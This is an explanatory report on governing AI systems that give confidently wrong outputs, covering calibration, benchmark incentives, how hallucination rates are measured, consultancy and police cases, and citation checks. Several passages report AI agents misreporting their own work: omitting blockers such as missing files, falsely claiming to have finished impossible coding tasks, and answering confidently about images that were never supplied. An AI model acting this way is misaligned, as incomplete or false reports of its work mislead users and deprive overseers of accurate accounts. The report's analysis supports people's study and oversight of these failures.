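# Governing AI Systems That Produce Confidently Wrong Outputs

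## What are confidently wrong outputs and how common are they?

AI systems sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones, so the people who rely on them get no warning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to give a date only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Someone who had asked only once would have received a specific wrong answer with no sign that it needed checking.

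A confidently wrong output is a false or unsupported output that a system presents with no sign of doubt. If a system gets a date wrong, answering "possibly June, but please check" is far less dangerous than stating June as fact. Most people call confidently wrong outputs hallucinations. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation" for confidently presented false content from generative AI.

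*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or the outside world. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and a model's summary reports that the regulator rejected it, the error is intrinsic, and anyone who reads the article can catch it. The invented birthday is extrinsic, and a reader can't detect it from the conversation alone.

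Confidently wrong outputs also mislead people who write about AI for a living. Axios reports in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that the New York Times found made-up or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job after he published made-up quotes from an AI tool in a story about a rogue AI agent.

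Systems that don't generate text, such as classifiers, can also be confidently wrong. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list and gives that choice a score. Many classifiers compute raw scores first, then raise *e* to the power of each and divide by the total, so the results add up to 1. Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays has the labels "pneumonia", "fracture" and "healthy", and produces raw scores of 8, 2 and 1. Pneumonia then gets a final score of about 0.997, but that number only compares the three labels with one another. A photograph of a shoe that happened to produce the same raw scores would also be labeled pneumonia at 99.7%, because the calculation doesn't include a "none of these" option.

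Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor and then report on the work, can also make confident false claims about their own actions. For example, an agent adding up figures from five spreadsheets might fail to open one and still present the total as complete. The user usually sees only the final message, not the steps.

At least two kinds of organisation share responsibility for all of these. The developer builds the underlying model and decides how to train it. The deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers, and chooses the tasks and who checks the results. For example, a hospital that gives its doctors an AI note-taking tool is a deployer.

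### Three things called confidence

When people complain that a model is overconfident, they may mean its wording, a percentage it outputs, or a probability it computes internally. These can differ completely, and treating them as the same thing causes much of the confusion about the problem.

When a human expert, who usually has a reputation to lose, states something without qualification, the wording signals confidence to the reader, but in a language model's output the same wording is mostly a matter of style. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

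If a user asks a model how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage, it may reply "95% sure". The model generates that figure by the same process it used to generate the answer. The figure may still be informative, but the only way to find out is to collect many such figures and compare them with how often the answers were right.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes an internal probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates suggest that its probability was spread over many days of the year, but each reply read as though there were only one candidate.

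A model assigns probability to specific strings of text, so a true fact with six natural phrasings has its probability split among them. This makes internal probability, too, an imperfect measure of whether an answer is right. Still, models often contain information about their own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activations helped predict whether its answers were accurate. Ordinary chat products rarely pass any of this information on to the user.

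### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, a tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

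| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 12 points |
| 95% | 500 | 390 | 78% | 17 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 17, or 12.5 points. Most of it comes from the bottom row, where errors are also most dangerous, because a user who took "95%" literally would expect 25 errors in those 500 answers and would get 110.

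A system can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. One that gave 50% confidence to every answer and was right half the time would have a calibration error of zero, but it would be useless for most purposes. Good calibration still helps deployers because they can send every answer below some confidence threshold to a person.

Training can damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, taken before and after the reinforcement learning that turned it into a usable assistant. The model was well calibrated before that stage and less so afterwards. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because it covers only one older model and one kind of question.

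### Why language models guess

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both contribute to confidently wrong outputs. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, and models seldom misspell. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from the rest of the text if the date itself is missing. But the model has still learned what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a plausible date.

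Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They compare writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong responses. The test for the sorter is half valid statements and half random errors. The paper then proves that

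error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses and δ measures how far off the model's calibration is at that one threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If δ is near zero and the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time, at least 19% or so of the generated answers will be wrong. And δ does tend to be near zero after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

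For facts without a pattern, the paper gives a more concrete figure, building on Kalai and Vempala's earlier result. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. A model has no trouble with Einstein's birthday, which appears everywhere, but is prone to error on a birthday that appears only in a single obituary.

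Some errors are of a different kind. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells out the word and counts reliably. Better models remove errors like this. Errors in the training text are another source of wrong outputs, but the bound above excludes them because it assumes that the text is entirely true.

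Cossio relays a proof that hallucination is inevitable. For any computable language model, one can construct a question-and-answer function on which the model gives a wrong output somewhere, however much training it gets. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and offer as a counterexample a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof allows one correct output per question and so counts "I don't know" as a failure. It shows that no model can be right about everything, but a system can still avoid being *confidently* wrong if it declines enough questions, as the counterexample does. For governance, the practical question that matters is how much less useful this makes the system.

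### A blank answer scores nothing

Developers could teach models to decline to answer more often during post-training, the second stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with published scores. Most award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and a blank earns 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises it.

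Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for abstention (declining to answer). The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

The remedy the authors propose is the one some school exams use, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, award 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is then

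*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, a slip; a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2, so the model does better to abstain. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9.

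Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold written into each question, so that the same model can be cautious when the stakes are high and guess more freely otherwise. They also want it included in mainstream benchmarks, because another specialist hallucination test would change little while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but how much of the problem it explains is less clear, because the paper does not measure how much benchmark scores influence any developer's post-training. Users may also prefer an answer to a refusal. If so, training on user ratings would lead models to guess even if benchmark scores had no influence.

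Real results at least show the effect of the scoring rule. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Anthropic's model Claude, repeats them. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

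| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

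On accuracy alone o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any serious penalty reverses the order.

### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

The same table contains three legitimate error rates for each model, and a vendor could advertise any of them as "the hallucination rate". For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it answers, and 33% of the questions it either gets wrong or declines to answer.

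The last of these denominators matters most because the best-known current test, AA-Omniscience, uses it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs this benchmark of factual recall. The benchmark takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. This share measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the full answer, rather than how often users get wrong answers.

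Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains the most quoted figures from this test, which are hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The benchmark then had 6,000 questions in six fields, from law and health to software engineering. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate and gpt-oss-20B, a small model from OpenAI, had the highest. The 94% means that when the model did not have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one anyway, not that 94% of all its answers were false.

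A lower rate does not imply a more knowledgeable model, although Stanford HAI says it implies one that is either more knowledgeable or better at recognising when it is unsure. A model that gets 50 questions in 100 right, 25 wrong and leaves 25 blank has a rate of 50%, because 25 of the 50 questions it did not get right were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the blanks and nothing else changes, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 83% (25 of 30).

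Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) interpret the range even more loosely in *Governing at Machine Speed*. They cite it as evidence that hallucination rates are unstable, and support this with the fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%. That fall comes from a different benchmark, KaBLE, which tests whether a model can separate what someone believes from what is true. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on tasks about true beliefs and 64.4% when the user expressed a false one. The mistake is understandable, since Stanford HAI's own list of highlights presents the two tests together in one paragraph.

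The report also includes much lower rates from a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which counts how often models introduce false information when they summarise news articles. The 15 models listed had rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. In this test, the models are given the source text, and the rate is calculated over all summaries. So "about 4%" and "about 90%" can both fairly describe models from the same year, and a deployer can't use either figure to predict the rate it will see with its own documents and questions.

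### Rates in late 2026

The Stanford figures describe models from around the start of 2026 and are already old. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is the penalty rule above with *t* = 0.5. These scores imply that Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is roughly 13% of the questions it answers and about 57% of the questions it does not get right.

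Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. They almost always decline to answer when they lack the right answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third, at 8%. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore weak evidence of quality, because a model that can answer very few questions correctly can still score well by declining the rest.

The best accuracy that Artificial Analysis has recorded rose quickly over the year, from 57% in April to 67% in September. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the best accuracy still rose to 79%. The best net score rose from 44 in September to 67.

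Much of the gain in top scores has come from models answering more questions correctly, and less of it from models declining to answer when uncertain. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this to leading accuracy "rather than low hallucinations". Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor's overall score by 7 points, but The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* that it also answered more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. A deployer that upgraded because of the overall score would have got a model that was right more often but also more likely to guess when uncertain. Gemini 4 is evidence that developers can reduce this guessing if they choose to.

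These questions were chosen to be hard enough that models fail some of them, so the error rates overstate what people would see with everyday queries. The rates also measure only recall. False reports by agents about their own work require different tests, and those results are less encouraging.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. On most tests of whether they behave as intended, the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a summary relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked the task, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".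 Whether or not the omissions count as deception, they leave the user with an incomplete report that looks complete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce them.

Earlier results are just as uneven. According to Hetzscholdt, when OpenAI removed the images from a set of prompts, its o3 model still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In an outside test, a later model, GPT-5.5, falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The tasks differ, so these numbers do not form a trend, but they suggest that honest reporting does not automatically improve with ability. OpenAI seems to treat honest reporting as something to measure separately, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has dedicated sections on deception about coding work and on what the model does when its search tool is broken.

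### Rarer errors, fewer checks

Fewer errors would mean less harm if people's behavior stayed the same, but a system that is nearly always right encourages automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to an automated system. Axios warns that if AI is accurate enough often enough, people might stop checking it altogether. Checking is also dull and can take up the time the tool was meant to save. In a March 2026 paper that Axios cites, the main reason service workers neglected to validate AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

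The remaining errors are also harder to spot. A reader will notice an absurd answer but can easily miss one wrong date in a report with forty correct ones.

Users are affected by the residual error rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong and still reach someone after all the checks. Suppose a model gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong and wary reviewers catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. Its replacement gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewers have relaxed and now catch 30% of errors, or 6, so 14 get through. These numbers are made up, and experiments would have to show how far real reviewers relax. On these figures, an organisation that cuts its model's errors by four fifths ends up worse off unless its reviewers still catch at least half of the remaining errors.

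## How did such errors get through in large organisations?

Large organisations usually have rules under which someone should catch a confidently wrong output before the public sees it, but several published such outputs in 2025 and 2026. Deloitte Australia's case is the best documented, because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) and the Department of Finance (2025) released their correspondence about it under freedom-of-information law.

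### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to give independent advice on whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework is the set of rules and software used to penalise welfare recipients who miss obligations such as looking for work.

The department agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool, running on the department's own cloud account, to analyse the system's code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that, just before issuing the report, its staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the tools a list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide.

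Completing a citation means filling in whatever is missing, and a model that lacks a title or page number can produce a plausible one, just as DeepSeek-V3 produced birthdays. Nobody treated this as risky, perhaps because it looks like clerical work. Six footnotes in the finished report each cited a page range from a 2021 book that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote.

Deloitte's correction replaced the book with a real chapter that Crawford had co-written, from the same year and publisher, so the tool may well have garbled a genuine source. That explanation fits less well for another invented work, a 2012 article on social security that the report attributed to Carolyn Adams. Deloitte replaced it with a 2014 article by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner. The two articles have only their author in common, so either the tool changed almost every detail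 or the replacement was never the original source.

At least two checks should have caught these errors. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against the source material, and it told the Department of Finance that reviewers had corrected some errors and missed others. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, looked at the footnotes too. Three days before delivery, it sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. But the footnotes for the invented works had no links, so anyone testing only links would have missed them.

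The academic Chris Rudge noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review first reported them (Fortune, 2025). The newspaper sent its questions on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, and Deloitte assured the department the same day that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Its planned press statement said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

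Five days later the newspaper's journalist pointed out more errors, this time in the body of the report. The shortened court summary misspelled a federal judge's name and attributed a quote to the judge that does not appear in the court's orders. It also cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders, which have no such paragraphs, and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Deloitte had missed these errors in its first re-check, which it did in a few hours while the newspaper waited.

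The department's staff also checked each reference and could not find works attributed to at least five other scholars or groups of scholars, though these works may exist. One footnote they marked as accurate had a web address that ended with the department's own domain name and "+2", repeated. ChatGPT leaves fragments like this when someone copies an answer with linked sources. This suggests, but does not prove, that a chatbot helped to find sources as well as format them.

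### Did the check fail, or did nobody do it?

Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September 2025, it said staff had followed their training and the firm's policies when reviewing the AI output, but had not caught everything. On 14 October, a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

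The published letters don't establish whether reviewers followed the procedure or skipped it. If they followed it and still let through a reference to a book that doesn't exist, the procedure needs changing to prevent a repeat. If they skipped it, the firm needs a way to notice when people do that.

The two organisations also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte wrote that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations the "nature and cause" of the errors. The department replied that nobody at Deloitte had ever told it AI was the cause, and asked for a written correction. It also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

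The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's value. The partner in charge was leaving the firm, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers.

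Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full re-review, and the firm issued a corrected report on 26 September. The firm added a disclosure of AI use to the methodology sections, but by its own description this covers the code-analysis tool that the client had approved. Its list of additions does not include the citation formatting, which caused the errors.

The government changed its contracts. New templates from the Department of Finance require an agency to either consent to a supplier's use of AI or refuse it. If the agency consents, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check their outputs and keep detailed records of how it used them. The Oberon Review reports that, under a government AI plan, contractors also remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI. The record-keeping rule is probably the most useful of these, because the Deloitte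 case already had what amounted to a consent form, and staff used AI for something it didn't cover.

A year later Deloitte had a similar problem with a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities, for which the government of Western Australia paid A$166,000. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The report still cited sources that do not exist, and critics began to point this out on Reddit in October 2026, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with the discovery.

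Deloitte called the errors minor. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but appeared as A$399 million. Nobody has shown that AI caused them, and they could be ordinary spreadsheet mistakes. From a disclosure, the client learns that AI was involved but not which sentences to check, and this one evidently didn't prompt anyone to look up the references before publication. The state is seeking a refund.

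### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025 KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. It stayed online for about eight months, until KPMG withdrew it in June 2026.

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, checked all 45 of the report's citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five point accurately to a real source. Another 28 are altered versions of real sources, mostly with the wrong title and often with the wrong author, and 12 are too vague to match to anything. Anyone at KPMG who looked up two of the 45 at random would have had a 99% chance of hitting at least one of the 40 bad ones, so it's hard to believe that anyone did.

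The count of 40 needs some care, though. GPTZero was confident enough to call only 16 of the 28 altered citations hallucinations and marked the other 12 "unsure". It also asked a more important question about the 33 citations that it could match to a source, which was whether the source backed up KPMG's claim. Putting its two sets of verdicts together gives this:

| Verdict on the citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
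| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five good citations fully supported the claim attached to it, while six of the sixteen "hallucinated" ones did. The numbers are small and the verdicts are one company's judgement, but they suggest that checking whether a source exists is a poor substitute for reading it. KPMG cited a story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as an example of AI agents, but the "agents" in the story were people. It also cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI to support claims about AI agents on a Japanese railway.

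GPTZero only infers that KPMG used AI. It argues that a person wouldn't repeatedly paraphrase titles or mistake a company in a headline for the author, and this is reasonable evidence. Its own detector also rated several passages as probably machine-written, but that evidence is weaker because such detectors have often been criticised for flagging human writing, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in their results.

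The evidence that the report contained false claims is much stronger. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service complained to the Financial Times that KPMG had wrongly described their use of AI. KPMG said that it was investigating and that it expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". So KPMG had a rule that would have caught the errors, but its statement leaves open who, if anyone, had the job of applying it to this report.

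### PwC and South Africa

The evidence about PwC is thinner. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists four reports that PwC's Middle East firm published between 2024 and 2026 with fake footnotes, invented citations and unverifiable claims. GPTZero again found the errors and inferred that AI had produced them. The OECD entry adds little independent confirmation, since its summary is labelled "AI generated". GPTZero has also flagged a report on loyalty programmes from the Canadian firm of EY, another big four accounting firm, and EY withdrew it.

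South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be AI fabrications, The Next Web reports. A careful organisation could more easily have missed these than the errors in KPMG's report. If exactly six were false, an official who looked up five citations at random would have had a 62% chance of finding nothing wrong. With twenty lookups, the chance would still have been about 11%. Spot checks are much more likely to reveal a problem in a document full of errors than in one with only a few. For a list of 67 references, the obvious answer is to look up all of them, which might take a day or two.

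### A football match that never took place

Most of the consultants' errors lost their clients money and embarrassed them, but West Midlands Police used a false output in advice that restricted what people could do. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group relied on the force's assessment when it barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The police's report cited as evidence an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

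When MPs on the Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, in early January 2026, he told them the match had come from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. Days later he wrote to the committee to correct this, having learned that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. AI use is therefore admitted here, as in Deloitte's 2025 case, and nobody has to rely on a detection company to establish it.

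The advisory group was supposed to weigh the police's evidence before deciding, but its members depended on the police for intelligence and had little reason to doubt that a match had happened. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case and found that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban rather than weighing the evidence first. People are less likely to suspect an invented match when it fits the conclusion they expect. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that month.

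### Outsiders found the errors

In the consultancy cases, an academic, Reddit users and a company selling a detection tool raised the alarm. At West Midlands Police, the source of the match emerged only after MPs asked questions. None of them had privileged access. Rudge knew the literature on welfare law well enough to notice a book that shouldn't be there, and UBS knew how it uses AI. Deloitte and KPMG could have asked people like these before publishing.

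Poor records made the errors harder to trace afterwards. Guildford gave Parliament a wrong account of his own force's work. A log of AI use attached to the report would have prevented this. Deloitte and its client argued over who had told whom about the cause. Outsiders have had to guess at KPMG's and PwC's use of AI from the pattern of mistakes.

Reviewers also seem to have concentrated on the argument and accepted the sources without checking them. Academic peer review has the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hundreds of false citations in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that three or more reviewers had read each paper. Reviewers there judge whether the research is sound, and few would think to look up a reference with a believable title and familiar authors.

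Deloitte said in 2025 that the corrections did not change its findings, and Western Australia's government said it had been told the same about the universities report. This may be true, but if removing a dozen sources from a report doesn't change its conclusions, the conclusions did not rest on those sources, and readers who took the footnotes as evidence were misled even where the conclusions were right.

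### Only discovered errors appear

All these cases are public because someone found the error, which limits what we can learn from them about organisations in general. When a reviewer catches an invented source before publication, the error doesn't make the news. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some AI errors in the 2025 report, and other firms may catch nearly all of theirs. In any collection of public scandals, outsiders will therefore appear to have found most of the errors, even if internal checks usually work.

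The cases also overrepresent false citations. GPTZero finds its targets with an automated search, and a citation is one of the few kinds of claim that a machine can check against public databases. Invented citations in court filings come to light because the other side's lawyers look them up. A wrong total or a misdescribed company is harder to spot. Guardian Australia reported the wrong sums in the universities report only after its references had drawn attention to it.

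Most consultancy work never becomes public. KPMG's report was marketing material that anyone could download, and The Next Web asks how much oversight applies to the advice the firm sells under contract. Outsiders can't check that advice, so the lack of scandals about it isn't evidence that it contains fewer errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports these organisations produced in the same period, so nobody can calculate a residual error rate from these cases.

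## Which technical checks can stop a wrong answer?

Ordinary software could have caught many of the false citations in the consultants' reports by checking whether the cited books appear in library catalogues. Other confidently wrong outputs need different checks. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant what a replacement battery costs and whether the warranty covers it. The shop can look up facts before the model writes anything, then compare the draft answer with its sources. It can also estimate how likely the answer is to be right and withhold it if that estimate is too low, but all of these checks let some errors through.

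### Looking things up first

Software should fetch the battery's price from the shop's product database and insert it into the reply, leaving the model to write only the sentence around it. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues likewise recommend that the model call a calculator or query a database for figures in the accounting firm's own work, instead of producing the numbers itself. The price can still be wrong if the database is out of date or the model looks up the wrong battery.

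A lookup can also check names after the model has written them. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often this happened in almost 40,000 outputs from each of five models. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the best of them did no better than the best model of 2024. The five included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. A registry lookup catches any name that isn't registered. It misses a real package that does the wrong job, and an invented one whose name an attacker has since registered.

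Answering the warranty question requires grounding, which means tying the answer to retrieved documents. The shop splits its documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, often adds matches from a keyword search, and puts the best ones into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them.

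Retrieving a reference text helps a lot when the system finds the right passage. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models consistently gave better answers with a reference text than without one. On biographies of little-known people, the small model Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 once all of them had the right Wikipedia page. But the researchers supplied that page, whereas a real system has to find it.

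*SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval-based systems, cites an evaluation in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated up to 33% of the time. According to the review, such errors can occur because a passage is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer, because two documents conflict, or because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. An agent that works in many steps may also base its next search on a claim it invented in an earlier step.

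Grounding also can't correct the source documents. If the shop changed its warranty last year and the old version is still in the collection, the assistant may repeat the old terms and cite them. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend storing each document with a version and a period of validity, so the search can leave out expired rules.

### Does the citation exist, and does it support the claim?

A grounded answer usually comes with citations, which look like evidence even if no one has checked them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

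Software can check fairly well whether a cited web page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% led to no page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. They then gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

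The GPT-5.1 figure is a little uncertain. The paper also reports that 1.8% of that model's final links were likely invented, and by its own definition these should be a subset of the dead links. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had just rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds. A deployer would do better to have ordinary software delete dead links than to ask the model to.

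For books and articles, the equivalent check is a search of bibliographic databases. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references and looked up 69,557 of them in three databases. By this test, the models had invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. But the databases have gaps. Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 of the "invented" references, and it identified eight as real. A database search would probably have caught the invented book in Deloitte's report, but it would also have flagged some genuine sources, especially court orders and government documents that academic databases don't cover.

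Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is much harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PwC in the United States had 14 models answer research questions with citations. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the team raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

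These numbers probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Another language model judged the claims, and any uncertain verdict counted as a failure. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. But *DeepTRACE* (2025), a separate audit of AI search and research tools, found similar citation accuracy, between 40% and 80%. Finding that a link leads to a page on the right subject tells a reader very little about whether the claim is true.

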